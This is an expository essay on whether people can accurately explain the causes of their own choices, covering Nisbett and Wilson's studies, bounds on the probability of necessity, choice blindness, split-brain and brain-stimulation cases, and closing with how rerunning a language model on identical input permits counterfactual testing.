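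Adair and Spinner concluded that similar answers from subjects and outsiders cannot serve as a clean test of introspective access. Experimenters sometimes describe a procedure to people who have not taken part and ask how they would respond, to learn what the procedure suggests to subjects. If these outsiders' answers match those of the real subjects, the subjects may only have been going along with those suggestions. Agreement between the two groups could therefore mean that they share a theory about causes, as Nisbett and Wilson thought, or that both picked up what the question seemed to call for.

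Smith and Miller also said that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute. The charge has some force, because Nisbett and Wilson count a wrong report as evidence that people lack access to their mental processes, and attribute a right one to a theory that happened to fit. They would seem to be refuted if people explained their own behavior better than observers did, but they allow that people may do this by knowing private facts, such as what they were paying attention to or that they generally hate being slapped on the back, without having observed any mental process.

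Nisbett and Wilson's own proposal for studying expert judgement suggests part of an answer. Suppose stockbrokers say how heavily they weighed a company's growth and its earnings in rating a series of shares. Nisbett and Wilson wanted researchers to compare these reports with what the same brokers had said before seeing the shares, or with what they believed about the average broker. This comparison controls for much of what a broker could know from training or from general beliefs about himself. Newell and Shanks report that later studies by Wright and Rip, Gavanski and Hoffman, and White found that people explained their own judgements better than observers did. They call the claim that observers always do as well "far too strong".

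### Asking about influence fairly

Newell and Shanks set out four requirements for any test of whether people are aware of what influenced them. The test must be reliable, meaning that people's answers are not affected by things irrelevant to the behaviour, such as the wish to look sensible. It must be relevant, meaning that the questions are about the information people actually used. It must be immediate, taking place during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards, before people forget. It must also be sensitive, meaning that people have good conditions for recalling what they know, ideally with the same cues they had when deciding.

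The stocking study does well on immediacy, because the interviewers asked for reasons as soon as a shopper announced her choice. It is weak on reliability, because shoppers may have been embarrassed, and on relevance if they were following a rule about successive pairs. Maier's results show why sensitivity matters. If he had stopped at his first question, he would have missed the subjects who mentioned the moving cord only when he pressed them. But pressing harder can also suggest an answer, as the subjects who credited the twirling weight show.

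The way people are asked about their decisions can affect how accurate their explanations seem. Newell and Shanks describe a study by Harries and colleagues in which doctors made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. The researchers worked out from these decisions how much weight each doctor had given to factors such as age and cholesterol. Ten months later, they showed each doctor 12 bar charts of such weights, including the doctor's own, and asked for the three that seemed closest to how he or she decided. The doctors included their own chart 48 percent of the time, which is better than the 25 percent expected by chance but still a modest result. In earlier research, people who had to state their weights in numbers had often done poorly, which may have been partly because the format was difficult.

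Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that evidence of unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of awareness behind it, and warn that researchers have perverse incentives. A striking result requires that something affect people's behaviour without their reporting its influence, so researchers who want such a result have good reason to measure behaviour carefully but little reason to look hard for awareness.

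Some other commentators objected that Newell and Shanks treat decisions as conscious unless someone proves otherwise. Shanks and Newell reject the opposite presumption, that decisions are unconscious until proven conscious. Checking an explanation requires neither presumption. Whether a shopper's statement about position is true depends on how position affected her choice, and her failure to mention position doesn't by itself show that she was unaware of it.

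Ogilvie and Carruthers made the opposite objection. They argued that someone who reports correctly and at once may still have worked out her answer after deciding, so the knowledge she reports may not have influenced her decision. Shanks and Newell concede that this is hard to rule out. They suggest checking whether people's verbal reports match their choices more closely than their emotional reactions do, and think the evidence so far suggests that they do. But a close match would not be conclusive, because people could also infer their reasons from the choices they had just made.

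### Cases chosen to produce errors

Nisbett and Wilson said they had picked situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. We therefore can't use these studies to estimate how often people misexplain themselves in everyday life, just as we can't use a collection of optical illusions to estimate how often people misjudge lengths. But they also said they had been bad at picking, and they were no better at predicting the effects than their subjects were at reporting them. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did matter.

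They also acknowledged that a factor can make a difference without being the main cause. In another of their studies, memorising certain word pairs doubled how often people gave a particular answer, but only from 10 to 20 percent. A participant who named a different influence as more important may have been right. A nightgown buyer who said she chose hers for the fabric may also have been right, provided she did not also insist that its position played no part.

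Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would explain themselves accurately when the real cause was noticeable and plausible and had few plausible rivals, and they did not claim that explanations are usually wrong. If a stranger walks up to someone and hits him, for example, the victim will know why he dislikes the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson also expected university admissions officers to be fairly accurate about how they weigh applications, because their institutions teach them what to look for. In both cases an outsider could give the same explanation. The studies leave open whether people could introspect better under more favourable conditions. Nisbett and Wilson thought that testing this would mean training people to introspect, telling them to watch their own thinking, and interrupting them in the middle of a decision.

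## What a group effect says about one person

A group experiment measures an average effect, so it can leave open whether a particular person was influenced. Suppose a detail in Amara's file makes managers choose her more often on average. A manager who says the detail made no difference to her decision may still be right, because she might have chosen Amara without it. Nisbett and Wilson's word-association study includes enough data to calculate how strongly a group result counts against such a denial.

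Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs and then answer questions such as one asking for the name of a detergent. Some of the pairs were cues for particular answers. They expected "ocean-moon", for example, to make students more likely to name Tide. All eight cues worked, and on average they doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10 to 20 percent. The students then explained each answer. Nearly all of them could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third said the words had probably had an effect.

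### Two answers for every student

Suppose a student memorised the word pair "ocean-moon", named Tide when asked for a detergent, and insists that the pair did not affect his answer. Whether he is right depends on what he would have said without the pair. In Holland's terms, he has two potential outcomes, one with the pair and one without it, and nobody can observe both.

If we count only whether a student says "Tide", there are four kinds of student. Some would say it with or without the cue, some would never say it, and some would say it only with the cue. A few might say it only without the cue, perhaps because they notice the hint and avoid the obvious answer. The experiment shows that the third kind outnumbers the fourth by 10 percent of the group. The third kind could be 10 percent of the group and the fourth none, or they could be 20 percent and 10 percent.

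Holland warned that when effects vary a lot between people, the average may be irrelevant to the person we care about, however carefully we estimate it. The average describes everyone only if the effect is the same for everyone. That is impossible here because each student either says "Tide" or doesn't, so the cue can't change any one student's answer by the average of a tenth.

The same problem affects the shock experiment, where the 12 subjects given the story about the pill took four times the usual current but only three said they had blamed the pill. If fourfold is a ratio of averages, those three could have taken 13 times the usual current while the other nine took the usual amount. That is unlikely, but it would mean the nine who saw no connection were right. To rule it out, we would need to know how much current each subject took.

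### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have happened without a factor, given that the factor was present and the event happened. For our student, it is the chance that he would not have said "Tide" without the cue, given that he saw the cue and said "Tide".

We can find limits on this probability if chance alone decided who saw the cue. This requires what Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, meaning that the two groups would have answered alike, on average, under the same conditions. Nisbett and Wilson's brief account doesn't describe how they assigned students to cues, so the calculation assumes random assignment. It also assumes that the average for all eight cues applies to Tide.

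Suppose 300 students see the cue and 60 of them say "Tide". Another 300 don't see it, and 30 of them say "Tide". Because the assignment was random, about 30 of the first 300 would also have said "Tide" without the cue. Even if all 30 are among the 60 who did say it, the other 30 said it because of the cue, so the probability of necessity is at least 30/60, or 0.5.

The probability could be higher, because the cue may have stopped some students from saying "Tide". If it stopped all 30 who would otherwise have said "Tide", then all 60 who did say it needed the cue, and the probability is 1. The only other limit is that the number who needed the cue cannot exceed the 270 who would not have said "Tide" without it, which makes no difference here because only 60 said it.

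If p1 is the rate of target answers with the cue and p0 is the rate without it, and the cue raises the rate, the same steps give

(p1 − p0) / p1 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − p0) / p1

The upper limit falls below 1 only when p1 and p0 add up to more than 1. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment on language models, the expert cue raised the rate of choosing the expert's option from about 22 to 88 percent. The formula implies that between 75 and 89 percent of the choices of that option made with the cue depended on it. For a model, these limits are only a temporary estimate, because an investigator can rerun each question without the cue.

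If the cue never stops anyone from saying "Tide", the probability of necessity is exactly 0.5. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It is plausible for word associations, but even a few exceptions change the result. If the cue stopped 6 of the 300 students from saying "Tide", only 24 of the 60 who said it would have done so without the cue, and the probability would rise to 0.6. So 0.5 is the lowest value consistent with the rates, but not necessarily the best guess.

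The rates are also uncertain. If half of the 81 students saw each cue and we treat all their answers as independent, the lower limit could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds.

Later work still needs limits. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that data generally cannot determine such probabilities exactly, because they depend on pairs of outcomes that nobody can observe together. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the limits to answers with a natural order, such as ratings of a teacher's accent. For these answers, the no-prevention assumption no longer gives a simple formula, but a computer can still calculate the limits.

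A cue can be necessary for many of the answers that follow it and still have no effect on most people. If the cue never stops anyone from saying "Tide", it changes the answers of only 30 of the 270 students who would not have said "Tide" without it, or 11 percent. Tian and Pearl call this proportion the probability of sufficiency. So a student may be right that memorising "ocean-moon" wouldn't make most people say "Tide", but wrong that it had no effect on him.

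### People who choose for themselves

Limits from a randomised experiment can be badly wrong for people who chose whether to be exposed to the factor. Tian and Pearl show this with invented figures for a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who chose to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who receive the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who don't. With these rates, the formula gives a lower limit of only 12.5 percent for the chance that the drug killed Mr. A.

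But among patients who decide for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, and 28 of the 1,000 who avoid it die. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would die if none of them took the drug. The patients who avoid it already account for all 28 deaths, so none of those who chose the drug would have died without it. Leaving aside sampling error, the chance that the drug killed Mr. A is therefore 100 percent.

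Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these numbers, but the problem does arise for self-explanations. A manager who chooses to read Amara's file first may already favour her. An experiment that randomises the order of the files measures the effect of order on managers in general, which may differ from the effect on those who choose to start with Amara.

### From answers to denials

Suppose all 60 students who saw the cue and said "Tide" deny that it made a difference. If the cue stopped nobody from saying "Tide", half of them would have said it anyway, so 30 denials are true and 30 are false, but the group result doesn't show which.

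About a third of Nisbett and Wilson's students did credit the word pairs when asked about them. If the same were true of our 60, 20 would credit the cue and 40 would deny its influence. We could say that half of the 40 were right only if the students whom the cue influenced were as likely as the others to credit it. Even if we know both rates exactly and the cue discouraged nobody from giving the answer it suggested, the share of false denials could be anywhere from 25 percent (10 of 40), if all 20 who credited the cue were right, to 75 percent (30 of 40), if all 20 were wrong.

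Courts face a similar question when someone falls ill after exposure to a hazard. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a defendant responsible if the exposure more than doubled the risk. The formula supports this rule when there is no confounding, because such an exposure was more likely than not necessary for the illness. The word pairs exactly doubled the rate on average, so they fall just short of this standard. But a cause that fails the test may still have been necessary in most cases, since the formula gives only a minimum probability.

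We can infer much more about individuals from group evidence when the response is rare without the factor. If no one says "Tide" without the cue, p0 is zero, and everyone who says it after seeing the cue does so because of the cue. Maier's two-cord problem comes close, because most of his subjects were stuck until he set the cord swinging. Those who solved it straight afterwards very probably needed the hint, so a subject who denied that it had helped was very probably wrong. An experimenter who wants to identify individual errors should choose a response that people almost never give unprompted.

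### The awareness ratio

Nisbett and Wilson knew that some students would have given the target answers without the cues, and tried to allow for this with an "awareness ratio". For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported that the cues had influenced them by an estimate of the number who really were influenced. The estimate was the number of students who gave the target answer with the cue minus the number who gave it without the cue. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244 percent.

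A ratio of 100 percent shows only that the number of people who say the cue influenced them matches the estimated number it influenced. It doesn't show perfect awareness. In our example, the estimate is 60 − 30 = 30. Suppose that 30 students also say the cue influenced them, and that it deterred nobody. The table shows two groups with the same ratio.

| | Everyone is right | Everyone is wrong |
|---|---|---|
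| 30 students who said "Tide" because of the cue | All 30 credit the cue | All 30 deny its influence |
| 30 students who would have said "Tide" anyway | All 30 deny its influence | All 30 credit the cue |
| Awareness ratio | 30/30 = 100% | 30/30 = 100% |

We can conclude more from ratios far from 100 percent. If the estimate is right, a ratio of 0 means that every student who was influenced failed to report it. At 244 percent, at least 59 percent of the students who credited the cue must have been wrong, provided the cue pushed nobody in the opposite direction. In general, the number of wrong reports is at least the difference between the number of students who report an influence and the number who were influenced.

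However, the estimates for single words must have been very rough. If about 40 students saw a cue, a rise from 10 to 20 percent means eight target answers instead of four. Chance could easily change that difference of four to one or seven. If four students said the cue had influenced them, the ratio would be 400 percent with a difference of one and 57 percent with a difference of seven. Ratios as far apart as 0 and 244 percent could therefore arise even if students were about equally aware of every cue.

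### A recipe for finding no self-insight

In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm (1984) describes the ideal conditions for proving that people lack self-insight. The experimenter deceives the participants, shows each of them only one version of the situation (a between-subjects design), and asks them to identify what the experiment varied. When they fail, the experimenter concludes that they don't understand the causes of their own behaviour.

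The author's full name, Sue Doe Nihm, is a pun on "pseudonym". The psychologist Michael Birnbaum lists the article among his own publications in *Brief Vita*, where he labels an earlier piece under the same name as satire. The 1984 article responds to a paper by Birnbaum and Stegner, so Birnbaum was answering himself, and the article is probably best read as a joke with a serious point.

The experimenter varies something between groups, and each subject sees only one version. A student who watched the cold version of the teacher's interview had no way of knowing that other students saw a warm one. If he can't identify warmth as the thing that varied, he has failed to guess the design of the experiment, but he may still understand his own reaction.

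This is a weaker objection to Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, in which they mostly avoided deception and often asked about the factor by name. The students in the word-pair study remembered the pairs and could consider whether the pairs had mattered. But to answer even a direct question, a student has to compare the answer he gave with the one he would have given without the pair, and the experimenter can't make that comparison for him either. A student who says he doesn't know whether the pair influenced him has made no mistake, while one who firmly denies it may be right but has claimed more than he could easily know.

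### What unanimous denial still proves

Even so, a group that uniformly denies a large effect must contain people who are wrong. If all 60 students who said "Tide" after seeing the cue deny that it made a difference, at least 30 of them are mistaken, whether or not the cue steered some students away from that answer. If the cue had raised the rate from 10 to 80 percent, at least seven in eight would be mistaken. The same argument applies to the shoppers who almost all denied that position had affected their choice of stockings.

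The argument works only if people deny that the factor made a difference, not just that they thought about it. It also weakens as more people say the factor influenced them. If 20 of the 60 students say the cue did, the minimum number of false denials falls from 30 to 10.

These counts assume that each student has one fixed answer with the cue and one without it. Tian and Pearl consider a similar assumption reasonable for machines and for patients' susceptibility to a drug, but less so for economies, where conditions change quickly. Word associations may change too. Suppose that every student has a 10 percent chance of saying "Tide" without the cue and a 20 percent chance with it. The cue has then influenced all 300 students who saw it, and any of them who says it had no effect on him is wrong. If instead each student's answers are fixed and the cue stops nobody from saying "Tide," it has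 influenced only 30. The expected totals are the same in both cases, so the experiment can't show which is right. To find out, someone would have to ask the same student the same question many times, with and without the cue, and stop him from remembering his earlier answers.

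## Getting evidence about one person at a time

Researchers can't erase a person's memory between questions, but they can still learn more about her than they could from a group average. They can give her many similar choices and work out what she responds to. They can also mislead her about which option she chose or, in a few medical cases, act directly on her brain.

### A hundred choices by one person

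Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table gave each home's score on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Each person made 100 choices, and the researchers varied the attributes from one pair to the next. They told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Participants then reported how much each attribute had counted and how they had combined the attributes.

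If someone nearly always takes the larger home, whatever else the table shows, size probably drives her choices. A statistical model makes this kind of inference for all nine attributes at once. In its standard form, the model gives home A a value

V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where a₁ to a₉ are the home's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and w₁ to w₉ are weights between −1 and 1. A weight of zero means that the attribute makes no difference to this person, and a negative weight means that she prefers less of it. Since people aren't perfectly consistent, the model turns the values of the two homes into a probability of choosing A:

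P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

The probability is one half when the homes have equal value and approaches 1 as A's value rises further above the other's. The number β reflects how consistently she chooses the home with the higher value. A computer then finds the weights that best fit her 100 choices.

Because the researchers set the attributes themselves, each weight estimates the causal effect of changing that attribute on this person's choices. But the weight is still an average over all her choices, so it doesn't show whether the kitchen determined her 37th.

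Many people don't calculate a full weighted sum. Some decide based on a single attribute. Some give equal weight to every attribute they care about, and some notice only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. These shortcuts can be combined, and Morris and colleagues tested six methods in all, including the full weighted sum, which was the best fit for only 40 percent of participants.

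The research consisted of five studies with 1,144 people. In three studies, 723 people made choices, and in the other two, 421 observers tried to work out how someone else had chosen. One study used real films instead of homes, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. The correlations in the table compare the weights people reported with the fitted weights.

| Choices | Number of choosers | Mean correlation, choosers | Mean correlation, observers | Choosers who named the whole method correctly |
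|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | about 0.63 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | not tested | 36% |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | about 0.32 | 47% |

One person in six would have named the whole method correctly by guessing. The choosers were right two to three times as often, though more than half still got some part wrong. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so naming it was enough to give them a perfect correlation. Without such people, the averages fall only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

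Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others. But each person's correlation was calculated from only nine attributes, so the averages are much more reliable than any one person's score.

### What the observers could not work out

Morris and colleagues paired each observer with one chooser. The observer saw all 100 of that person's choices, clicked on each chosen option, and then answered the same questions about how the chooser had decided. The choosers did better, even though only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. The choosers' correlations were 27 percent higher than the observers' for homes and 78 percent higher for films, and the choosers were 24 to 35 percent more likely to name the whole method correctly.

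This is a fairer comparison than the one in Nisbett and Bellows's study, where observers had only summaries. If choosers had relied only on common sense, or on observing their own choices, the observers should have matched them.

As Nisbett and Wilson allowed, the choosers may still have relied on private facts about themselves, such as having always hated small homes, rather than introspection. Morris and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. Observers from a similar background to their chooser were no more accurate than other observers, and choosers with more experience of renting homes or picking films were no more accurate than other choosers. The researchers accept that this doesn't settle the matter, and suggest altering how people choose in a way nobody would predict, for instance with a subtle visual cue, and seeing whether people can report the change.

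A participant who faces 100 tables may also adopt a rule on purpose, such as always taking the bigger home. Her explanation would then be accurate because she had chosen the rule herself, but it wouldn't tell us much about decisions people make without setting a rule. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that repeated, low-stakes choices may encourage simple strategies that are easy to report, although people who used more complex strategies were also quite accurate.

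The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, separate from the 1,144 participants, and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. The scientists were almost exactly right in predicting that 36 percent of people would name the whole method. Researchers have since given language models a similar test of whether they can report their own weights.

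### Why the fitted weights may be wrong

Some earlier studies may have found less self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone uses the full weighted sum. Suppose Dana cares equally about size, kitchen quality and quiet, and chooses whichever home is better on more of them. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.4 for each of the other two attributes. Home B scores 0.1 for size and 0.5 for each of the others. Dana chooses B because it is better on two attributes. If she had added up the scores with equal weights, she would have chosen A, by 1.7 to 1.1. A researcher who assumes that she adds up scores will infer from choices like this that she gives size little weight. Her accurate report that all three attributes counted equally will then look wrong.

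Allowing for six methods reduces this problem, but the fitted weights are still estimates. The model assumes that a person keeps the same weights and the same method for all 100 choices. It also assumes that attributes don't interact, as they would if someone minded traffic only when the home was small. Morris and colleagues tested the fitting on artificial choosers whose weights and methods they knew. The fitting identified the right shortcuts for at least 80 percent of them and recovered the weights almost perfectly. These artificial choosers followed the model's assumptions by design, so the test doesn't show that real people choose in one of the six ways.

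Morris and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as lower bounds, because errors in the model add noise, which weakens correlations. That is reasonable for random errors, but the model also affected how they scored the reports. Participants reported their weights in three formats: a rating for every attribute, a list of the attributes they cared about, and the one attribute they used most. The researchers combined the three answers according to which methods best fitted that person's choices, so they judged someone who seemed to use a single attribute mainly on whether she named the right one. They say other ways of analysing the weights gave similar results.

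Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about how well parents know what drives their school choices. In one of their four studies, 202 parents of high-school-aged children made 14 choices, each among three imaginary schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. The parents then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.54, and the averages in the other studies were slightly lower. If the parents had followed their stated weights, they would have made a different choice about 16 percent of the time.

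Since 14 choices give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights, even a parent with perfect self-knowledge would not score 1. Cash and Oppenheimer therefore simulated parents who always chose the school with the highest weighted sum, using the weights that the real parents had stated. The simulated parents averaged 0.77, which is a fairer standard than 1 for judging the real parents' 0.54. It is probably still too demanding, because a real parent may choose inconsistently or use a shortcut and still report her priorities correctly.

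The correlations in the two projects also measure different things. Morris and colleagues asked whether each person knew which attributes mattered more to her and which mattered less. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and asked whether the parents who claimed to give it more weight than other parents really did. If every parent cared most about graduation rates and said so, each would do well on the first measure, but the second would depend on small differences between parents, which are hard to estimate and report. The correlation of 0.54 may therefore be too low an estimate of how well parents know their own priorities. The school study had no observers, so we can't tell from it whether parents knew more about their choices than an outsider could work out.

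### Defending a choice one did not make

An experimenter can sometimes show that an explanation of a particular choice is false by asking someone to explain a choice they didn't make. Fitted weights don't show this. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Each participant saw 15 pairs. For three of those pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. When the participant pointed to one, he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

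The researchers excluded two people who saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these, or 13 percent, at the time. Including every swap they might have identified in the interviews afterwards raised the total to no more than 26 percent. Among those who noticed none, 84 percent said they would have spotted such a swap. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* cites later demonstrations with consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms.

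Some participants cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say that he chose her for her dark hair. The woman he picked didn't have dark hair, so we can reject his explanation without knowing anything about other people. Other participants described the face they had really chosen, for instance by praising the woman's smile while holding a photograph of someone who looked solemn. But many explanations, such as that she had a nice face, would fit either photograph, so we can't tell from the swap whether they are true of the original choice.

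Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented choice blindness as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's research, which they said no experimental programme was continuing. It is less clear how much choice blindness reveals about ordinary explanations. Raters who didn't know which choices were genuine found people's explanations of swapped and genuine choices equally emotional, detailed and confident. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, confabulation could be the norm, and truthful reporting would need to be proved.

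That reading goes well beyond the evidence. The ratings show that listeners can't identify a false explanation by its style, but true explanations could sound the same as false ones. When there was no swap, the researchers knew which face a participant had chosen but not what had attracted her to it, so they couldn't check her explanation. A swap also gives people false evidence about what they did. A shopper who takes the wrong coat home and praises its lining is mistaken about which coat she has, but she may still know why she chose the other one.

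Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this with two computer experiments in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In one, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer swapped 8 of each person's 30 choices. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs again, they identified 83 percent of the swaps they had not reported, and seldom picked a pair that had not been swapped.

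Ten of the 41 had not reported any swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. Their explanations were false, but they weren't confabulating, because they knew they hadn't chosen those pictures. Pupils often widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened more after a swap than after a genuine choice, even when they didn't mention the swap.

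The other experiment, which used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, was more like the original study but gave weaker evidence that participants noticed swaps without saying so. Its 23 participants reported 60 percent of the swaps, but later picked out only 29 percent of the ones they hadn't reported. About a third of the pairs they picked were wrong. Their pupils widened even after swaps that they neither reported nor picked out later. Pupil size alone can't show whether they noticed these swaps and then forgot them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, or whether their pupils responded to something they weren't aware of.

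Grassi and colleagues accept that a card trick may work differently from a computer experiment. A participant at a computer can suppose that she pressed the wrong key, but one who is handed a photograph by the experimenter has no such explanation and may trust what she sees over what she remembers. Many of the original participants were surprised, and some disbelieving, when they learned of the swaps, which suggests that they had not been hiding what they knew. Others may well have kept quiet, but the computer experiments don't show how many.

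### Acting directly on the brain

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In these split-brain patients, information that reaches one half may not reach the other. Signals from the left side of the visual field go to the right half of the brain, while the left half usually controls speech.

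In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage split-brain patient known as P.S. They briefly showed him a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled speech had received no information about the snow.

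The experimenters had good evidence that the snow led P.S. to choose the shovel, because they controlled what each half of his brain received. Gazzaniga later argued that the left half of everyone's brain contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of the person's behaviour. The case shows that a person can readily produce a false explanation when he lacks the relevant information. It doesn't show how often people with intact brains lack that information.

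Surgeons also stimulate the brains of awake patients with a weak electric current to find the areas they must avoid cutting. Wilder Penfield, who pioneered the technique, reported that when the current moved a patient's hand, the patient would say, "I didn't do that. You did," rather than invent a reason for the movement.

Other patients did give reasons. In 1998, Itzhak Fried and colleagues described a 16-year-old girl with epilepsy who laughed whenever they applied current to a small area near the front of the left half of her brain. She explained her laughter differently each time, saying, for example, that a picture of a horse was funny or that the people standing around her were. Her laughter followed the current so reliably that the current almost certainly caused it. But she also felt amused, so the current may have made the horse seem funny. If so, her explanation left out the main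 cause but may not have been entirely false.

José Delgado described a similar difficulty in the 1960s. One of his patients turned and looked around each time Delgado applied a current, and gave reasons such as looking for slippers or having heard a noise. Delgado couldn't tell whether the patient was making up a reason for the movement or had hallucinated something and gone to look for it. He knew that the current started the process, but not what happened between the current and the movement.

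People can also be wrong about whether they moved at all. In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported stimulating the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. Stimulating one region made patients want to move, and a stronger current made them believe they had moved when their muscles had not been active. Stimulating another region made patients move, but they denied moving.

These cases are too rare and unusual to show how accurate people's explanations generally are. Much of the split-brain evidence comes from about a dozen patients. Doctors place electrodes to suit treatment rather than research, and most of the patients have epilepsy or a tumour that may have changed how their brains work. Stimulation is also imprecise, because a current affects many nerve cells at once and its effects can spread to connected areas. It can show that stimulating a region produces laughter, but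 not that the same region was responsible when the patient laughed at a joke the day before. Writers on confabulation also tend to retell the striking cases, but stimulation doesn't always produce a false explanation, as Penfield's patients show.

### Why a person cannot be rerun

The girl's doctors could apply the same current again and see whether she laughed again. A decision is much harder to repeat, because making it changes the person. A manager who has already chosen Amara remembers doing so, and may choose her again just to be consistent.

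The choice-blindness experiments show how quickly people can change during an experiment. Participants became suspicious once they had caught one swap, so Johansson and colleagues repeated their analysis without any trials that followed a person's first detection. In the colour-photograph experiment by Grassi and colleagues, the odds that a participant would report a swap rose by about 90 percent with each new swap. Participants' pupils also reacted less as the swaps went on.

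Preferences can change too. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, cite evidence that people like a rejected option more within seconds of receiving it as if they had chosen it. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people rejected an outcome they had wanted if they reached it through the wrong movement, and that this also changed their later preferences. So a second trial with the same options would test someone with different preferences.

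Morris and colleagues gave people a new pair of homes each time so that no one had to repeat a choice, but people can also tire or learn over 100 new choices. A participant might read all nine rows of the table at first and check only the size by the end. Fitted weights would blend the two approaches, while her report might describe only the later one. The researchers found no sign that people's methods changed greatly during the task, but to combine the choices they had to assume that those methods stayed roughly the same.

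Testing a single decision directly would require repeating it far more times than anyone could manage. Suppose that reducing Amara's experience in the file lowers the manager's chance of choosing her from 60 to 40 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an investigator would need about 100 independent decisions with each version of the file. The manager would have to choose between Amara and Ben about 200 times, without remembering her earlier decisions.

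## Running a model again on the same input

A language model can make the 200 decisions that the manager can't. An investigator can submit the job description and the two files 100 times with Amara's full experience and 100 times with less. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes current language models as stateless, meaning they keep no internal memory. No run therefore affects the next, so a model can't choose Amara again to be consistent, get tired halfway through, or grow suspicious as participants did in the choice-blindness experiments.

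If the same input always produces the same output, rerunning the model also removes what Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, because the investigator can observe the model's answer to the same question both with and without the cue. The investigator can check that the answer is stable by running the unchanged prompt a few more times.

### What an exact rerun requires

An exact rerun needs the same weights and the same prompt, down to the last character. The prompt may be longer than the user realises, because a chat product can add the developer's instructions, the date or notes from the user's earlier conversations. The product has to supply such notes because the model itself keeps no memory between conversations.

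The sampler, which is the software that picks each token, must also make the same picks. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but with any other method the investigator needs the ones the sampler used in the original run. Computers usually generate these from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. But if the investigator restarts partway through an answer, reusing the seed would start the sequence from the beginning, so Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random-number generator at every token.

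Finally, the model's arithmetic has to come out the same, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Models often don't repeat themselves at temperature zero, which normally means greedy decoding, though many people assume they always will. This happens because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

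In a language model, this order can depend on how busy the server is. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, this changes the last digits of the model's scores, which can change the chosen token when the top two are nearly tied. One different token can change the rest of the answer, because the model calculates every later token from the text so far.

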